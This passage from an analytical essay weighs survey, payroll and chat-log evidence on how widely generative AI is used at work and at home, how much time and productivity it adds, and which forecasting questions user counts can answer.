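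The AI Futures Project cares most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to use AI to build better AI, and thinks this could lead to a very rapid rise in capability within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. But the number of ChatGPT accounts is almost no evidence of whether AI will improve itself, so even perfect adoption data could not settle their largest disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

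Both sides use the same survey as evidence about ordinary workers. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how widely technologies were used the same number of years after each one's first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread only as fast as the PC. The PC is a mixed precedent for anyone expecting rapid economic change, because IBM launched its version in 1981 and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

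### Wide but shallow use at work

Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reported that half of Americans now use AI at work, based on a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees conducted between 4 and 19 February 2026. Gallup's own report, Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, shows that this half includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Twenty-eight percent of employees used it at least a few times a week, and 13 percent used it daily, up from 10 percent two quarters earlier. Regular use is growing but remains well below half.

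Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 55 percent of adults used it for other purposes.

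In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI. But no task had a rate of AI use above 70 percent, and only about 3 percent of tasks had one above 50 percent. Across occupations, use ranged from 5 percent of animal caretakers to 87 percent of computer and information research scientists. Some of these figures may be based on as few as 20 people, so surprising ones, such as 61 percent of construction equipment operators, could be due to chance.

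Clerical workers use AI much less than researchers expected. A statistical prediction based on how much AI could speed up the work put use among receptionists at 54 percent, but the actual rate was 8 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold these workers back. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on such obstacles, most of which a better AI model would not remove.

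Workers who do the same task also differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task explains 11 percent of the variation in use, and adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13 percent. Accounting for differences between individual workers raises it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others in similar jobs hardly use it at all.

Experience may explain part of the difference. Workers who had started using AI at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks they performed. The average worker performed 4.7 tasks. The result fits the idea that people use AI for more tasks as they learn, but those who start early may simply be keener on it.

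If people learn to use AI at home and then take those skills to work, a billion consumer users could be an early sign of deeper use in the workplace. Bick and colleagues tested the opposite direction. From differences in workers' tasks, they estimated that using AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by about 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 25 to 76. Their estimate doesn't measure how many people who use AI at home will go on to use it for their jobs.

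Epoch AI's polls also show a good deal of overlap between personal and work use. Its *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that in March, half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 38 percent among people on free plans, 58 percent among those who paid for a plan themselves and 76 percent among those whose employer paid. Employer subscriptions may encourage work use, or employers may buy them for workers who already use AI heavily.

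Of those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal use, 27 percent said it had replaced some of their tasks and 21 percent said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) reports that about 20 percent of all full-time workers said AI had taken over parts of their job. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If 60 percent of employed people had used AI that week, and half of them used it at least as much for work, the 27 percent would be only about 8 percent of all workers. Allwork.Space may have applied a figure for AI users to all full-time workers. It also reports that most users did only one or two tasks with AI on their busiest day.

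The best sign that organisations are beginning to adapt comes from a July poll of about 1,100 employed adults. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that 20 percent had given AI at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This changes who does the work as well as workers' personal habits. But the poll asked about ten kinds of task and counted anyone who had shifted just one, so the 20 percent figure is a poor measure of how much work has moved from people to AI.

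Chat records are a poor substitute for such surveys. Bick and colleagues compared how AI use was divided among tasks in their results and in records from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.34. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT messages were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs that include this as a separate task. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is drafting a legal document, but the software that sorts the messages may classify the request as editing. The records also exclude people who don't use AI.

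### Time saved, output and pay

Bick, Blandin and Deming also run a quarterly tracker of how much AI helps people at work. The first three rows below come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the last follows from them:

| Measure | Start | Latest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Share of all working hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
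| Share of all working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | about a third |
| Assisted share of a weekly user's hours | 14.5% | 16.1% | 11% |

The first row runs from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, and the others cover roughly the same period. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from more people using AI, so the FRED Blog's conclusion that existing users are relying on AI more heavily is true only to a small extent. Bick and colleagues found that the average time work users spent with AI was flat.

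Models improved enormously over this period. If better models were enough to overcome the obstacles at work, both use and savings per user should have grown much faster. Reported hours could understate the use of agents, because someone who hands a two-hour job to an agent and checks the result in five minutes might report only five minutes of AI use. But that would have raised the time saved per hour of use, which did not rise. So far, the evidence on ordinary workers favours Narayanan and Kapoor. However, the figures are averages based on people's own estimates and could hide much faster change among programmers.

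Time saved is also only part of what matters for productivity. Bick and colleagues write the effect on the whole economy as a sum over all tasks:

productivity gain = Σ (task's share of all work × share of workers who use AI for it × gain from using it)

Suppose a task makes up 10 percent of all work, 40 percent of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 25 percent more productive at it. Productivity across the economy then rises by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1 percent. This formula doesn't include the number of people with a ChatGPT account, so measured productivity would not change if another hundred million people started using ChatGPT to plan holidays.

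The formula also assumes that workers turn greater efficiency into more output, but they may prefer to work less hard. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37 percent had done so in the past week. Those weekly users spent 3.8 percent less time working by using it, which averages to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. The American tracker's figure for the same quarter was similar, at 1.8 percent (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, 2026). About half of the Korean users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20 percent.

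Suh and Oh also asked workers how much they produced compared with before they used AI. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was practically zero (0.008). They conclude that workers mostly take the time they save as leisure during working hours.

But a correlation near zero does not mean that output stayed the same. Suppose AI lets two people do their work in 10 percent less time. One does the same work and finishes early, while the other fills the time and produces 11 percent more. Both have become equally productive, but the time saved and the extra output belong to different people. The share of time that users spent on leisure at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, which seems to account for well under half of the time saved. Thirty-six percent of users said their output had fallen, which raises doubts about how well people can answer such a question. The survey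 is good evidence that time savings can't simply be counted as extra economic output, but weaker evidence of where the saved time went.

Payroll records avoid the problem of people judging their own output. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI had no significant effect on either by 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, so small effects on pay are not surprising. The data end before agents became common, and comparing workers who use AI with those who don't can miss changes that affect both groups.

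National statistics are no clearer. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The tracker helps explain why, since the share of working hours saved rose only from 1.62 percent in early 2025 to 2.16 percent a year later. Even if workers had turned all of the extra time into output, productivity growth would have been about half a percentage point higher that year, and normal year-to-year changes can easily hide an effect of that size. Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, so AI can contribute to growth before it makes anyone more productive.

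Some of AI's benefit may come at home, where productivity statistics don't measure it. Blank and colleagues found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent much more time on leisure websites but no less time on productive ones, such as education and job-hunting sites. They infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

That estimate needs caution because the efficiency gain comes from a model of how households divide their time. Browsing records show how long people spent online but not what they got done. The estimated increase in leisure browsing, about 4.5-fold, is also so large that it is hard to believe, and households whose browsing habits made ChatGPT useful to them may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, so it is quite possible that consumers have gained more than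 the productivity figures suggest.

### The models most people use

The number of AI users is also a poor measure of which abilities have reached them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. This was partly because most users had no subscription, which limited their access, and partly because users had to select a reasoning model themselves. Use of reasoning models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

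Access to the best models still depends heavily on price. Free plans tend to offer smaller models, and when chips are scarce, companies give the newest abilities to subscribers and businesses first. Even if a billion people use AI, many of them may be using much weaker models than the newest ones.

Free users eventually get features that were once limited to paying customers. Eight months after OpenAI began charging $200 a month for unlimited use of its best reasoning model, it gave everyone some automatic reasoning with GPT-5. Providers can afford to give such features away as models become cheaper to run. Forecasters estimating what most people can do with AI should therefore look at the free models and how far they lag behind the best ones.

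Even the best public models can't yet do many jobs unaided. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Some of the slow change in workplaces may therefore be due to the models' limits as well as organisations' reluctance to change. If the models' limits are the main obstacle, diffusion could speed up quickly when models improve.

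AI companies are adopting AI much faster than most workplaces. Epoch AI found in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth at that rate can't last long, since it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year. But it supports the AI Futures Project's argument that the average worker is a poor guide to the users who matter most for AI progress. A few thousand researchers could greatly change how they work without visibly affecting ChatGPT's user count.

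The gap between public and private models makes user counts even less informative about capability. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Nobody outside the companies uses these models, so consumer adoption doesn't measure how capable they are. But it does show how quickly they could reach the public, since OpenAI could offer one to its more than a billion existing users if it decided to release it and had enough chips.

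### Where adoption data help a forecaster

The table rates counts of consumer users as evidence for different forecasts and lists better evidence where it exists.

| Forecasting question | Value of user counts | Better or additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could a company offer a new feature to at once? | Strong | Limits on free plans and spare computing capacity |
| Will more people use AI a year from now? | Strong | Repeated surveys with the same questions |
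| How many people will use AI in five years? | Weak | Internet access and the share of people who refuse to use AI |
| How much computing will consumer services need? | Weak | Tokens per user and computation per token |
| How many people will use AI regularly at work? | Weak | Surveys of workers that ask how often they use it |
| Which abilities will most people have access to? | Weak | The models on free plans and how often people use them |
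| How much working time will AI save? | Almost none | Surveys of hours, checked against measured output |
| Will organisations change who does what? | Almost none | Delegated tasks, job descriptions and hiring |
| Will AI raise productivity or change pay? | None | Output statistics and payroll records |
| How capable are the best public models? | None | Tests on real work |
| How capable are unreleased models? | None | Company disclosures and outside testing |
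| Will AI speed up AI research? | None | Records of use and results inside AI companies |
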